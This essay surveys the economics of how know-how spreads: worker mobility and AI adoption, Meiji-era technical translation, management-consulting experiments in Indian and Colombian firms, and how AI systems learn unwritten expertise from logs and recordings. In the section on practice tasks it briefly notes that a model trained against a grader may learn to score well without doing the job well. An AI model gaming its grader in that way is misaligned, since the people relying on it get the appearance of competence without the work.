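A firm that hires an experienced worker gets their skill on the first day, along with their knowledge of what failed at their previous employer. This matters most for new technologies, which few people understand. Hobler (*Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, 2025) studied the spread of predictive AI, the main kind that firms adopted in the 2010s, using data on nearly all American LinkedIn profiles. He counts a firm as an adopter once it employs someone whose job title or description mentions AI skills. When a firm adopts, its excess probability of hiring from earlier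 adopters rises by 15%. The first people it hires from them tend to be experienced rather than junior, which suggests that firms want practical experience of implementing AI as well as technical training.

This is partly circular, because hiring an AI worker can by definition make a firm an adopter. In some estimates, Hobler addresses this by leaving out the workers whose profiles he used to date each firm's adoption.

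He then built a model in which firms and workers learn from each other and workers take time to find new jobs. When calibrated to the American data, the model produces an S-shaped adoption curve that reaches 5% of firms after about three years and 50% after about twelve. Only around 5% of adoption happens without outside hiring. Early on, nearly every firm in the model would adopt if it could find an experienced worker, but only half of the matches that would allow adoption take place.

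When Hobler changes the model to match European labour markets, where people stay longer in their jobs, the time to reach 50% rises by two-thirds, to about 20 years. Going from European to American mobility therefore removes eight of the 20 years, or 40% of the delay. If nothing else changed, the know-how share s in the formula for the total delay would have to be at least 0.4 in the European case, since even American workers do not move instantly. This estimate depends on the model's assumption that adopters need scarce, specialised skills, so it indicates how much worker mobility could matter for a technology of that kind. Starting to use a chatbot takes far less skill, although reorganising a business around one may not.

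*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) found that companies had higher sales when they hired from employers with a larger share of AI workers. The study traced AI workers through 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and linked them to the accounts of 3,502 public companies. Holding a company's own labour, capital and materials constant, doubling the share of AI workers at the employers it hired from was associated with about 0.35% higher sales, an elasticity of about 0.005. That effect is small, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. Relative to their numbers, Wang and colleagues estimated the gain at two to three times that from hiring other IT workers.

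They also found that the benefit depended on where the workers came from. Hiring from flat companies, which have few layers of management, or from companies that ran many experiments brought gains, while hiring from others brought little or none. Their explanation is that AI workers in such companies see how their systems perform in practice and become generalists, so they have more to pass on. This is hard to judge because the measure of flatness divides a company's number of employees by its number of management levels. The number of levels cannot exceed twelve, so very large companies almost always score as flat. Some of the apparent benefit of hiring from flat companies may therefore be a benefit of hiring from large ones.

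The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because successful companies may attract workers from the leading AI employers. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals. The resulting estimates had the same sign but were so much larger that the researchers interpret only the sign.

Hiring is a poor way to acquire a practice that many people carry out together. Szulanski restricted his survey to such practices. A mechanic hired from the better mill can recognize a failing loom by its sound, but cannot bring along the production planners who allow time for repairs. Hiring is also slowest when a technology is new and the skill is most valuable, because few workers have experience with it.

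### When nobody knows the best way yet

Experts, visits, and hiring all require someone who already has the know-how, and in the early years of a major technology there may be no such person. Before cotton spinning was mechanized, people did much of it at home, so owners of the first spinning mills had to learn how to run a factory as well as the machines.

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses archival records of individual French plants to study this period. Mechanised spinning mills at first had low productivity, which varied widely from mill to mill, as owners worked out things like plant layout by trial and error. Productivity grew quickly over the following decades. Most of the growth came from the least productive mills disappearing, while new entrants adopted better ways of organising production. Industries that could introduce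 new technology without reorganising did not show the same pattern.

Correcting a mill's layout is expensive even when the owner knows the right one, because the walls and machinery are already in place. This may be one reason so much of the improvement came from old mills closing and new ones opening. Faster teaching would have helped the new mills most, and only after somebody had found a good layout. Part of the decades-long delay was therefore spent discovering that layout, and part was spent waiting for old mills to fail. Neither part belongs in the know-how share, which covers the transfer of skills that someone already has. AI might also shorten the discovery stage, for example by simulating layouts, but that would be a different benefit from spreading best practice.

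### Writing it down

By the mid-nineteenth century, much of what mill owners had learned was in print. An 1851 American manual for cotton spinners covered the dimensions of the building, the gearing that carried power through it, and the operation and maintenance of each machine.

Nearly all the cost of such a book lies in producing the first copy, and von Hippel's analysis gives a further reason why so much goes unwritten. If recording a piece of know-how costs C and saves b each time someone needs it, the effort pays only when

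n × b > C,

where n is the number of future uses. Makers of custom computer chips met this condition. Every customer needed to know what the factory could produce, so the manufacturers built that knowledge into design software. Each customer's own requirements mattered for only one chip, so there was much less reason to write them all down for the manufacturer. A mechanic's knowledge of one mill's looms is in a similar position. Even when n is large, the benefits may be spread across so many people that none of them will pay C alone.

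Japan solved this problem on a national scale in the late nineteenth century, which makes it the closest precedent for mass codification by AI. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 major languages and found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and not many more were in Japanese. Translators could do little to help because Japanese lacked words for the new machines. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the government set out to modernise the country. It produced a large technical dictionary and then paid for translations, and about 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

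Japan's exports changed soon afterwards. In 1883, 80% were still primary products such as raw materials. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled, and it stayed around 60% until the Second World War.

A dozen other things were changing in Japan at the time, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. For each one they measured how closely the vocabulary of its technical manuals resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If a and b are lists of how often each word appears in the two sets of texts, the measure is their cosine similarity,

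(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 when the texts have no words in common and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Textiles scored high and charcoal-making scored low, so the measure indicates how much each industry stood to gain from British inventions. It does not depend on what the Japanese chose to translate.

Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had annual export growth 12 percentage points faster between 1880 and 1910, and annual productivity growth 1.2 points faster. This relationship appeared only after the technical books did. Until 1890, Japan's exports were shifting away from industries that relied on British technology, as they were in the rest of Asia. Regions where people spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a similar but weaker pattern, and other regions on average showed no such pattern.

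This is good evidence that readable technical knowledge can matter a great deal, and the timing is hard to explain by railways or banks, which many poorer countries also built. It is weaker evidence that books were enough. Juhász and colleagues themselves say access to technical knowledge may be "necessary (although not sufficient)". The Japanese government also hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad, and both probably went disproportionately to the industries with the most to learn from Britain. These efforts began well before the export boom, but the skills they taught may have taken a decade or more to affect exports. A comparison between industries also doesn't measure how much of Japan's overall growth came from the translations.

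The whole process also took decades. The books didn't arrive in quantity until the 1880s. Japan had no modern textile mills in 1870, but by 1910 its spinning mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as British ones, and its weaving mills 98%. Forty years is quick for an economy starting from almost nothing, but it is about the average adoption lag that economists have measured between countries.

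Today's laggard firms in rich countries can already read the same manuals as frontier firms, so translating existing texts would do little for them. The Japanese translators worked from foreign books, but an AI system codifying a good mechanic's judgement would first have to obtain knowledge that no book contains.

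## What experiments with management practices show

Books may not explain how a good mechanic hears that a loom is failing, but they do cover most of the routines of a well-run factory, such as servicing looms on a schedule, counting defects every day and labelling the stock. Business schools teach these routines and consultants sell them, yet many firms that would profit from them don't use them. Economists can check whether a firm follows such a routine, and can send consultants to some firms and not to others. Management has therefore become the best-measured case of profitable know-how that fails to spread.

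### Scoring a factory from 1 to 5

The standard measure comes from the World Management Survey, which the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began in the 2000s. An interviewer telephones a factory manager, asks open questions about 18 practices, and scores each answer from 1 for the worst practice to 5 for the best. The questions concern how the factory monitors its work, sets targets, and rewards people, and the firm's score is the average. American manufacturers with 100 to 5,000 employees averaged 3.33 and similar Indian firms 2.69, according to Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*

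Managers can overrate how well their own firms are run. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) reports that Colombian managers rated their firms at 3.76 on average, while interviewers' scores averaged 2.50. American managers rated their firms lower than the Colombians did, at 3.57, and came much closer to their actual score of 3.32.

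Scoring all firms on a single scale treats management as a technology, with some practices better than others almost everywhere. On the rival "contingency" view, each firm already manages in the way that suits its circumstances. For example, a mill that pays very low wages might sensibly mend faulty cloth instead of preventing the faults, in which case it would have no better practice to learn.

To estimate how much of a productivity gap goes with management, economists multiply the gap in scores by the productivity associated with each point:

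share = b × (M₁ − M₂) / (ln A₁ − ln A₂).

M is the management score, A is total factor productivity, and b is the rise in ln A that accompanies one extra point in M. In *The New Empirical Economics of Management*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2014) use this kind of accounting to attribute about a quarter of productivity gaps, both between and within countries, to management. Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and Van Reenen later estimated the share at 30% for gaps between countries, a figure cited by Iacovone and colleagues.

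These shares are only as reliable as b. High-scoring firms also differ in other ways. A review by the research programme PEDL (2017) notes that they have better-educated managers and that firms run by their owners' families score much worse. If those differences raise productivity by themselves, b is too high. Errors in scoring the telephone interviews bias b downward. An experiment avoids both problems by changing a firm's practices and leaving the rest of the firm alone.

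### Seventeen weaving firms near Mumbai

In 2008 Bloom and colleagues hired a large international consultancy to improve mills that wove cotton cloth. The mills belonged to family firms, most of them around 20 years old, with about 270 employees on average. The consultancy offered 66 firms free help, and 17 accepted. Most of the others said they didn't need it or couldn't spare their senior managers for a day a week.

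The 17 firms had 28 plants. The researchers randomly chose 14 to receive the full treatment and 6 to serve as controls. They also tracked practices in the other 8, which had no consultants of their own.

The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories. These included servicing looms regularly, recording why machines broke down, analysing defects daily, sorting yarn by type and colour, and rewarding good performance. In the first month the consultants assessed each of the 20 experimental plants, set up performance records, and gave the firm a detailed report. They then spent four months helping the 14 treated plants carry out the recommendations, with a consultant at each plant for about 15 days a month. When a plant began holding daily production meetings, for example, the consultant attended for the first few weeks and showed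 the managers how to run them.

The plants often already had the information they needed. Before the consultants came, 93% of the treated plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% reviewed the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard procedure for acting on them. A faulty loom could go on spoiling cloth for weeks. With a daily review, managers could deal with it at the next day's meeting.

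Treated plants went from using 25.6% of the practices to 63.4%. Their productivity rose by 17% in the first year, according to the version Bloom and colleagues published in 2013. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that defects fell by roughly half, output rose by 9.4%, and profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant a year. The researchers paid a discounted $75,000 per treated plant for advice with a market value of about $250,000, so the extra profit would have covered even the full price within a year. Apart from the consultants' fees, the changes cost each firm less than $3,000.

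The sample was very small, and the estimates depended on the method. In the 2011 working paper, the researchers estimated a productivity gain of 11% by combining changes in output, stocks and labour. But they had about 100 weeks of data for each plant, and they tested whether chance could explain the results. They calculated the effect for each of the 12,376 ways to choose 11 treated firms out of 17, then compared the actual result with the whole set. The fall in defects was larger than chance would plausibly produce, but they could not rule out chance for the fall in yarn stocks. The consultants, who had an interest in the outcome, also collected the performance data, although a member of the research team visited about every other month to check the figures.

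Every two months the consultants recorded why each plant was not using each missing practice. They used a flow chart to check first whether there were outside obstacles such as labour law, then whether the plant knew of the practice and had the staff for it, and finally whether the owner expected it to be profitable. At the start, the firms had never heard of about 15% of the practices. They knew of roughly another 45% but wrongly thought them unprofitable. Many owners, for instance, had heard of preventive maintenance but preferred to run a loom until it broke. Others saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as their neighbours'. Money was not the obstacle, since the median firm invested $140,000 during the two years of the study.

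The consultants soon made owners aware of the practices, but convincing them took longer. The consultants typically persuaded a mill to try preventive maintenance on a few machines, and the mill extended it once the trial had worked. The owners' lack of time then limited further adoption. They already worked 68 hours a week on average, and some put decisions off.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used far more of them than the control plants did. The firms had copied many practices to their other plants, but few had spread between firms. The firms often said that practices had lapsed because managers had left and directors lacked time.

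### Cheaper consultants, shared consultants and trips to America

Few small firms could pay $250,000 for advice. Iacovone and colleagues worked with the Colombian government to test cheaper versions on 159 makers of car parts, averaging about 58 employees. All received a two-week assessment of 141 practices. One group of 53 then had six months of one-to-one help from local consultants. Another 53 were assigned similar help in groups of three to eight firms, mostly in conference rooms, with a monthly visit to each plant. The remaining 53 received only the assessment.

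| Programme | Consultants' time | Cost per firm | Rise in practices compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 733 hours per plant | $250,000 at market prices | 26 points |
| Colombia, one-to-one | 500 hours per firm | $28,950 | 8 to 10 points |
| Colombia, groups | 408 hours, shared by the group | $10,500 | 8 to 10 points |

The two countries' points are not quite equivalent, because the Indian study counted practices as present or absent and the Colombian one graded them. Colombian firms also started from a higher level and had less to gain. Even so, price alone is a poor guide to results, since sharing consultants cut the cost by nearly two-thirds without reducing the improvement in management.

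Group help appears to have raised sales and profits more than one-to-one help did. Over the next three years, sales rose by 28 to 33% and profits by 5 to 26% in the firms assigned to groups, depending on the estimation method. The effects of one-to-one help were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. But the researchers often could not rule out that the two versions worked equally well. The groups also started more than a year late because of a payment delay, so the two sets of firms applied the advice in different years.

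The gains have lasted. Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney (2026), in *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade*, find sales and profits about 50% higher in the firms that received group consulting. The World Bank's *The large and sustained impacts of Group Consulting on firm performance* reports that 75% of control firms were still operating by 2024, and that survival was 11 to 13 percentage points higher among firms assigned to groups. Among the firms that were worst managed at the start, 92% of those assigned to groups survived, compared with 62% of the controls. The estimated gain in annual profit, $382,000, seems enormous for a $10,500 course. The early estimate of $273,000 had a confidence interval from $17,400 to $528,000, so the true gain could be far smaller and still be a very good return.

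Iacovone and colleagues tested whether the weaker firms in each group learned from the strongest, and found that having an expert firm in the group made no detectable difference to whether the others improved at a practice. Firms improved more at the practices that the rest of their group was also improving. They may have learned by experimenting together, but the consultants had also set each group to work on shared priorities, which would produce the same pattern. In later interviews, managers said they valued comparing their company with others and seeing that other firms had the same problems.

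Under the Marshall Plan, the United States paid for Italian managers to train at American firms between 1952 and 1958 and helped Italian companies obtain advanced machines. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compares companies that took part with companies that had been due to take part but were excluded by an unexpected budget cut. Companies that sent managers to the United States performed better for at least fifteen years. Those that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off, and the two kinds of help worked better together. These results suggest that training improves performance even without new machines, which the evidence from the Chinese steel plants did not settle.

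During the Second World War, the US government's Training Within Industry programme ran courses of about ten hours that taught factory supervisors to instruct workers, improve working methods, and handle disputes. The economists Nicola Bianchi and Michela Giorcelli studied the thousands of firms that applied and found lasting improvements in the performance and management of those that received the training. Although the courses were short, supervisors practised on problems from their own departments with an instructor watching, and they could use what they had learned in their factories the same week.

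### Would telling the owners have been enough?

The Indian experiment comes close to separating the effect of a diagnosis from the effect of hands-on help. The control plants received the assessment and the written report but not the four months of help. Their use of the 38 practices rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 38 points in the treated plants. So about a third of the change came with the diagnosis, and two-thirds came with having someone there while habits changed. The diagnosis may account for less than a third, because some plants might have improved without it and every plant in the experiment received one. The control plants mostly left out the harder practices, such as daily quality meetings.

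The consultants did some teaching, but much of their work was persuading owners. The treated firms' other plants, which had no consultants, raised their use of the practices by 17.5 percentage points, nearly half the gain in the treated plants. By then the owners had seen the results, and the firms had managers who had already put the practices in place. Evidently, a convinced owner with an experienced manager nearby could do without much of the consultancy.

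Bloom and colleagues conclude that missing or mistaken information was the main reason firms had not acted. In 58% of the cases they examined, consultants in the Colombian trial similarly blamed the owner's mistaken belief that a practice would not be profitable. They blamed lack of staff or money in only 6%. In both countries, though, the consultants filled in the flow chart, and because they sell advice, they are likely to think that firms that decline it are misinformed.

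Limited attention explains some findings that missing information does not. The Indian plants dropped half of the practices they had adopted, although an owner who had learned that a practice was profitable should have kept it. Some of those practices may not have suited the plants, as the contingency view would predict. But the firms themselves blamed directors who had no time to keep the routines going and managers who left and took their know-how with them. The unread defect records suggest the same problem, since the mills had paid someone to record the information but nobody had time to use it.

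Weak incentives are a less convincing explanation, at least for the owners. A 50% tariff protected the mills from imported cloth. Better-run firms could not easily expand and take their business, because owners trusted only relatives with important decisions and had too few brothers and sons to run a larger firm. This weak competition explains how badly run mills survived, but not why the managing directors, who were also the largest shareholders, passed up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

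Employees' incentives may matter more. Daily records of stock and output make theft easier to detect, so a plant manager might have reason to tell the owner that keeping them is a waste of time. If the owner believed this, the flow chart would list it as the owner's mistaken belief. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports an experiment in which a small payment to workers made firms more likely to adopt a new technology, which information alone would not explain.

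Cheap AI advice would have solved only part of this problem. An AI system can compare a mill with a list of best practices for almost nothing, and trials with business owners now test what such advice achieves. But 49 of the 66 Indian firms turned down free expert help, and owners who think their firms are well run have little reason to ask a chatbot what to fix. Judging by the Indian figures, a system that only diagnosed problems would probably produce about a third of the change in practices, and only among firms willing to be diagnosed.

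AI could help more where managers' attention is scarce. A system that analyzed the defect log every night and identified which loom the manager should stop in the morning would do some of the work that lapsed when directors became busy, and it would still be there when staff left for other jobs. None of these experiments tested such a system. It would need accurate records, which some employees might prefer not to keep, and a manager with the authority to stop the loom.

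The typical mill had operated for about 20 years without most of these practices, and five months of consulting established many of them. If the know-how share s covers only the time spent learning, it was about 2% in this case, and instant teaching would have saved almost no time. If s also covers the years in which owners did not know about the practices or did not believe in them, it could account for most of the 20 years. AI would then have to convince owners as well as teach them, and in India convincing them took a working trial on their own looms.

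## How AI systems pick up unwritten knowledge

For most of the history of computing, computers could not acquire a mechanic's unwritten know-how, because a programmer first had to state the rules.

### Why older software needed rules

Programmers could automate payroll because clerks could say what steps they followed. People do many other ordinary tasks without knowing what rules they follow, so they have no rules to give a programmer. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gives the examples of breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse, and writing a persuasive paragraph. He calls this constraint Polanyi's paradox and uses it to explain why computers took over so much bookkeeping and clerical work but so little work that needs judgement, even as computing became more than a trillion times cheaper.

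One way around the paradox is to change the surroundings until the task needs no judgement. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position, but replacing a broken windscreen required a technician because every job was slightly different.

AI systems can pick up unwritten knowledge by learning from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. A programmer who defines a chair as an object with legs, a seat, and a back will miss chairs that have no back, and loosening the definition lets in tables. A machine-learning system instead starts with many pictures that people have labelled and estimates which features make an object likely to be a chair. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) describe the difference in general terms in *Generative AI at Work*. In ordinary software, a programmer supplies the instructions f that turn an input X into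 an output Y = f(X). Machine learning infers f from many pairs of X and Y. If the outputs are the decisions of good workers, f can include things those workers do without being aware of them.

A large model stores what it learns in billions of numbers, called weights, which a firm can copy but nobody can read as a set of rules.

### A mechanic's repairs as training data

Suppose the frontier mill wants to capture how its mechanics diagnose a stopped loom. For each stoppage, it records the symptoms, the sensor readings, the repair the mechanic tried first, and an outcome, such as whether the loom was still running a week later. Here are invented figures for 100 stoppages in which the yarn had snapped and the bearing housing was hot.

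| First repair | Stoppages | Still running after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the bearing | 60 | 54 |
| Tightened the drive belt | 40 | 12 |

A model that simply imitated the mechanics would recommend a new bearing 60% of the time. If the mill trains it only on the repairs that worked, it will recommend a new bearing in 54 cases out of 66, or 82%, because it is now predicting what a successful mechanic would do. The mill could go further and have the model estimate the chance of success for each repair, then choose the repair a that maximises

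P(success | symptoms, a).

Here that means fitting a new bearing every time, since that worked in 90% of cases and tightening the belt worked in 30%. A clerk could work this out by hand with only two repairs and two symptoms, but a model can use hundreds of clues at once. It may find that the belt is the more likely cause on looms that have stood idle over a weekend, even if no mechanic has ever mentioned it.

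The mill then tests the model on stoppages left out of the training data. This test is incomplete because when the model recommends something the mechanic didn't try, the mill can't tell from the log whether it would have worked. To find out, the mill has to have some mechanics use the model's recommendations on real looms and compare their results with those of mechanics working alone.

### Learning from transcripts

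Some work produces, as a by-product, a record that an AI system can learn from. *Augmented Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Raymond, 2022) describes a large software company that gives technical support by online chat. Its support agents had learned from experience and coaching how to ask diagnostic questions, what symptoms common faults produce, and how to match a customer's description to a technical problem. An AI system learned from the company's past chats and suggested replies to agents as they worked. The company also had data on how often agents resolved problems and how satisfied customers were, which could be used to connect what agents wrote with how well it worked. The least skilled agents gained most from the tool, as one would expect if it was passing on what the best agents already knew.

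AI can also turn transcripts into advice that people can read. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 700 exchanges in which a young pupil made a mistake in maths. Earlier researchers had asked expert tutors how they would reply to each mistake, and had turned interviews with four expert tutors into a three-step method. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the experts' thinking from 320 of the exchanges. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, split them into groups of 85 to 99, gave the groups different kinds of guidance, and had them reply to new mistakes.

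| Guidance the novices received | How far they scored below experts (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's advice, written without seeing the exchanges | 0.48 |
| The method from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's advice, written after seeing the exchanges | −0.09 |

Guidance drawn from examples of what experts did was better than guidance drawn from interviews in which experts described what they do. But the advantage came mostly from replies sounding more caring, and the two groups' replies did not differ detectably in usefulness. GPT-4o advised acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, which any tutor could have put into words.

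GPT-4o also assigned the scores, although Cho and colleagues compared them with ratings by eight experienced tutors. In a companion test, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than replies GPT-4o wrote with no guidance. Either GPT-4o was already nearly as good as an expert tutor, or the scores leave out much of what makes expert tutors good. The experiment did not measure whether pupils learned more.

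### Recording people at their computers

Office software usually records the result of a task but not the method. A company's accounts may show that a clerk filed an expense claim, but not what she checked first. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, released in June 2026, is meant for tasks that are "easier to show than to describe". The user performs the task once on a Mac, and an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, writes reusable instructions called a skill. Older tools replayed the same clicks, but this one describes the logic of the task, according to the article *Record and Replay* (2026).

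*Work2Skill* (2026) tests a similar method. People carried out 350 computer tasks while software recorded the screen, keystrokes, mouse movements and, where possible, the names of the buttons they clicked. An AI agent examined each recording, went back to anything unclear, and wrote a skill. Of 64 everyday office and personal tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 15 without the skills and 31 with them.

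That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the model was repeating the same tasks that people had demonstrated. The researchers therefore changed details of the tasks, such as a flight's destination and date. GPT-5.5 completed 24 of the 64 altered tasks without the skills and 30 with them. That gain could be luck, but the three other models tested gained four to six tasks each, so the skills probably carry over to some extent. The recordings of the original 64 tasks averaged two minutes, so the study is evidence that AI can capture short procedures, but it provides little evidence about judgement that takes years to develop.

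Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. Meta recorded its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements in 2026 to train AI models, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company mainly wanted to teach the models basic computer skills, such as using dropdown menus, rather than its employees' expertise. It suspended the programme after staff protested and an engineer found that people across the company could see the data. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any models on the recordings.

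NEC, the Japanese technology company, credits learning from browser logs for its agent's 80.4% success rate on WebArena, a test of web tasks on which people scored 78.2%. But the agent also generates several possible actions at each step and picks the best, so the score does not show how much the logs contributed.

### Demonstrations and practice tasks made to order

Besides using examples from ordinary work, developers can commission experts to demonstrate a task, as the researchers who collected the tutors' replies did, or to write practice tasks with a marking scheme. One task used in *Work2Skill* is to book a restaurant table for ten, with three fallback restaurants and a list of eight requirements. GPT-5.5 scored 100 out of 100 with the new method's skill and 55 with guidance that two earlier methods extracted from the same demonstration. The new method's skill included a warning to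 recheck details that the website might reset and an instruction to deal with the fallbacks before confirming the booking.

The researchers used the marking scheme only to test the models, but developers can also use one for training. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This is easier for the expert than explaining the skill, since a mechanic who can't say how he diagnoses a loom can still recognise a good repair. But the model may learn to score well without doing the job well.

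### Interviews by AI

Interviewers have long known that experts reveal more when they have a concrete problem in front of them. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system for preserving energy-industry expertise that combines structured interviews with sessions in which experts think aloud as they work. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) reports interviews with two specialists that used sample tasks as well as direct questions. Human interviewers are expensive, but AI could question everyone in a company.

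In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent went from one employee to another in simulated companies to reconstruct descriptions of database tables from the parts each person knew. It recovered nearly all of the information (94.9% recall), often without reaching the person it had come from. But the descriptions were already in words, so the experiment tested how well AI can gather scattered facts, which is useful in a large company but easier than drawing out a skill. Real employees may also be too busy or unwilling to answer.

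An AI interviewer is also limited to what the expert can put into words, which was the weakness of the interview method in the tutoring study.

### Sensors for manual work

Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory cannot replace, and it is now a leading example of a physical skill that machines learn from recorded data. In 2014 Autor compared Google's self-driving car to a train on invisible tracks, because it relied on maps that engineers had prepared by hand and needed a human to take over when the road didn't match them. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig described fleets of autonomous vehicles that learn on an industrial scale from the data they send back.

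Driving is well suited to learning from recordings because cameras can record what the driver sees, the controls register what the driver does, and a collision or sudden stop shows that something went wrong. A mill could fit its looms with microphones and vibration sensors to pick up some of what a mechanic hears. The feel of a bearing is harder to record because the mechanic senses it by touch.

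The industries with the most to gain from codifying know-how may therefore be among those where it is hardest to record. *AI’s economic impact may lie in codifying organizational knowledge* (2026), a summary by the business school IESE of work by Martin Beraja and Eduard Talamàs, lists trucking, food manufacturing, and construction among the industries where codifying know-how would be most valuable. All three score low on standard measures of how much language models can help. They produce useful data, but much of the work is physical and depends on local conditions.

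### Where capture fails

A missing clue can limit what a model learns, however many examples it has. Suppose the log shows nothing unusual for another 200 stoppages at the mill. The mechanic listens to each loom, replacing the bearing if he hears a rumble and adjusting the yarn tension if he doesn't. The new bearing works in 96 of 120 cases and the adjustment in 64 of 80. Both have an 80% success rate, so there is no reason in the log to prefer either.

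Suppose each loom had one of these two faults and the right repair always works. Then 112 looms had a bad bearing: the 96 that the mechanic fixed with a new bearing and the 16 on which he wrongly adjusted the tension. A model given only the log does best by recommending a new bearing every time, which would fix 112 of the 200 looms, or 56%, compared with the mechanic's 80%. More log entries of the same kind would not close this gap, but adding sound recordings of the looms might.

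*Work2Skill* gives a real example of the same problem. When the researchers withheld the keystroke logs and the marks that the logs added to the screenshots, GPT-5.5 completed only 17 of the original 64 tasks, compared with 15 when it had no skill.

Outcome data can also be slow to arrive or missing. The support chats lasted 48 minutes on average, so the company soon knew whether a reply had helped. A mill may need years to find out whether a new maintenance routine makes its looms last longer, and by then it will have changed other things too. A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. In these cases, developers have to use a substitute, such as an AI's rating of a tutor's reply, and the quality of the substitute limits how good the model can become.

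Rare cases are less of a problem when many workers' records go into one system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the support tool saved the most time on relatively rare problems. Their data covered about 3 million chats by 3,000 agents. The least common topics made up 10% of the chats, or about 300,000 in total but only about 100 per agent. A mill has far fewer examples. If a fault strikes each loom once in 1,000 years on average, a mill with 100 looms will see it about once a decade. If 1,000 such mills agreed to share their records with a loom manufacturer, the manufacturer would see it about 100 times a year.

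Even a well-trained model may learn things that are true in only one place. For example, one loom in the frontier mill might run hot because it stands next to a boiler. A model trained there might learn to ignore high temperatures on that loom, which would be a mistake anywhere else. The altered tasks in *Work2Skill* did not test for this, since they used the same programs as the originals. The laggard mill would need to supply its own records. It may have some, since most of the Indian mills in the consulting experiment already recorded their defects, but a list of defects does not show what the mechanics did about them.

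Models also copy bad habits. Training on successful cases removes only the habits that cause failures. If a mechanic replaces bearings that only need cleaning, the looms run well afterwards, and the model learns an expensive habit as good practice. The mill could include the cost of each repair in the outcome, but it would first have to suspect a problem. AI advice can also affect the examples that later models learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the best support agents, whose chats were the most worth learning from, did slightly lower-quality work once they had the tool.

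### Unwritten, unsayable and secret knowledge

AI has made the most progress with knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. If an expert can record a procedure by performing it for two minutes, many more procedures become worth recording, including some that only a few colleagues will need. The results so far cover fairly simple tasks, and someone still has to check that the instructions are right.

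AI systems have made uneven progress in learning knowledge that nobody can put into words. Models learn it well when computers already record what the expert perceives and does, and when results arrive quickly and in large numbers. Customer-support chats meet all of these conditions. A loom mechanic's work meets few of them, although better sensors could change that.

Whether AI can learn a secret depends on who controls the records. An employer that records its staff may capture tricks they would rather keep to themselves, which is one reason workers resist being recorded. AI has changed much less between firms. However good the technology becomes, a lagging mill cannot train a model on a leading mill's repair logs unless the leading mill agrees to share them.

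## When AI passes expertise to people

A model that has learned from the best mechanics' repairs helps a mill only when other mechanics act on its recommendations. They may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. After a year with the tool, they may be better mechanics, or they may only be quicker at following its recommendations. Researchers have now studied how thousands of people use AI advice at work, mostly in office jobs.

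### The customer-support study

The most detailed evidence comes from the software company whose support chats became training data for an AI assistant. In the version of their study published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 support agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses.

The assistant's developer built it on a version of OpenAI's GPT. The training data recorded the outcome of each past chat, how long it took and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. Further training favoured replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and the assistant made none when it had too little data on a problem.

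The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran these sessions. Managers avoided sending a whole team at once because customers would have had to wait, and the company had budgeted for a limited number of licences. Colleagues doing the same job therefore got the assistant at different times, which allowed the researchers to compare them using an equation that is, in outline,

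resolutions per hour = agent effect + month effect + experience effect + β × AI.

The first three terms remove lasting differences between agents, events that affect everyone (such as tax season), and improvement with time in the job. β is the remaining change when an agent gets the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 extra resolutions per hour, a 15% gain on the earlier average of 1.97. Customer satisfaction hardly changed.

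Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, so the rollout was not a randomised experiment. But the company had begun with a small randomised pilot. The 22 agents who received the assistant in the pilot improved more than colleagues who didn't yet have it, and the difference was similar to that in the wider rollout.

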